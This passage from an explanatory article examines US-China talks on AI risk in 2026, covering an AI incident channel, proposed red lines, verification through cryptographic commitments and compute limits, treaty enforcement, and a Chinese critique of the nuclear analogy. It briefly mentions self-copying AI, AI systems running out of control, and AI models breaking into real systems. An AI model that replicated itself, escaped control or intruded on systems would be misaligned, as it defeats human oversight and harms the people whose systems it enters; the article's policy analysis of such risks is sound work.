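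Eight days later Trump and Xi met again, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump restated his opposition to global rules. New American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

| Proposal | What a government would give up | Position in early December 2026 |
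|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Very little | US and China agreed in 2024 |
| A channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy | US and China agreed to set one up |
| International red lines for AI | Depends on the lines chosen | No sign of an agreement by the deadline |
| A worldwide slowdown | Growth and possible military advantage | Trump played it down; Beijing attacked Amodei's version |

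The two agreements concern the items on the list that require the least of governments. The incident channel is not a prohibition, so red lines are not the only way for countries to cooperate without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Two governments can promise to warn each other about a runaway AI system even if one of them thinks there will never be one.

### Can anyone verify a red line?

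Participants at the Athens Roundtable warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification. Vague words such as "unduly" make the problem worse. The participants also expected any limit on self-improvement to look arbitrary, because AI systems already help improve other AI systems.

Checking what developers do during training is a partial answer, because inspectors then have something to measure. Compulsory independent testing and cryptographic commitments both had strong support in Athens. To make such a commitment, a company runs its training records through a formula that produces a short code, then gives the code to an inspector. If the company later alters the records, they will no longer match the code.

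This catches a company that alters its past records, but not one that leaves a training run out of them. To find the missing run, inspectors would need reports from the data centres that supply computing power. Chip controls are again an obstacle, because a Chinese company that had smuggled in its chips would be reluctant to declare where they were.

Limits based on computing power also go out of date. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, after three years a dangerous model would need only an eighth of the original amount and could fall well below the limit. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would cover more and more ordinary companies.

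Verification is still possible, but these difficulties favour narrow rules about visible acts over broad rules about what a system can do. The Lima statement avoided the problem of verification, since neither country would ever let the other inspect its nuclear command system, and neither had much reason to cheat.

### Would governments enforce what they signed?

In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. CeSIA and The Future Society cite it as evidence that red lines already exist. China adopted the recommendation, and its state surveillance remains among the most extensive in the world. The recommendation was not binding, so countries faced no penalty for breaking it.

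Binding treaties have a mixed record too. The campaign's organisers point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which rivals negotiated during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining, and the convention had no inspectors to detect it. The later Chemical Weapons Convention created a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The contrast suggests that inspections matter more than how absolute the prohibition sounds.

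For AI, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that can license and punish companies, and an international body to check compliance. Some Athens participants preferred to ask courts to apply existing weapons treaties to AI, which would spare governments from negotiating new ones. That could work for AI that assists with weapons, but no existing treaty prohibits AI systems that copy themselves.

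Participants also expected governments and companies to claim exemptions for national security, and to argue that light human oversight was enough because they had to beat a rival such as China. This is a serious weakness, because a country's most dangerous project might be a military one. A weakly enforced red line falls far short of an absolute ban, but it could still give officials and researchers a public promise to cite when they object to such a project.

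### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Much of the case for international red lines relies on nuclear history. One proposal, for example, is for an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia, scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that the nuclear comparison misleads policymakers.

They use the term disruptive-technology error for the mistake of assuming that AI resembles nuclear technology because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. Nuclear weapons require large facilities that outsiders can watch and scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium. AI spreads through open-source software and has many uses, so they consider it more like solar power.

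The dangers also differ. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know who has the material. With AI, they argue, there is "shared ignorance" (共同无知), meaning that neither regulators nor developers can predict what the risks will be or where they will appear. The great powers therefore have no agreed "risk bottom line" (风险底线) for their competition over AI.

The other mistake is to treat China and the United States like the Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War. China and the United States depend on each other economically, while the Cold War rivals hardly traded. The two Cold War governments could also settle most nuclear questions between themselves, but many countries and companies can build or use AI. Su and Jia warn that if governments expect a nuclear-style regime that excludes latecomers, they may race to develop AI before it takes effect. They also say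 that American hawks use the Cold War comparison to win support for a harder line on China.

Their argument is strongest against any plan to contain AI by restricting who may have it, because once a company publishes a model's weights, inspectors cannot collect all the copies. The argument is weaker for the training of the most advanced models, which still takes large numbers of specialised chips in big data centres. Inspectors could count those more easily than they could track software.

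The criticism does not apply to the Lima statement, which is about real nuclear weapons and does not depend on any comparison. The statement is also a small exception to the claim that the two countries share no bottom line. But shared ignorance is as much a problem for red lines as for probabilities because, as Russell acknowledged, any list can leave dangers out.

Su and Jia add that events such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed governments to control nuclear risks, and that there had not yet been a similar crisis with AI. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the following year, and some press reports compared the new AI incident channel to it. AI models broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, a few months before Trump and Xi agreed on the channel, though neither announcement cited those incidents as the reason. A hotline for AI would also have a problem that the nuclear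 one did not. A government usually knows when it has fired a missile, but it may learn from the victims that an AI system produced in its country is out of control.
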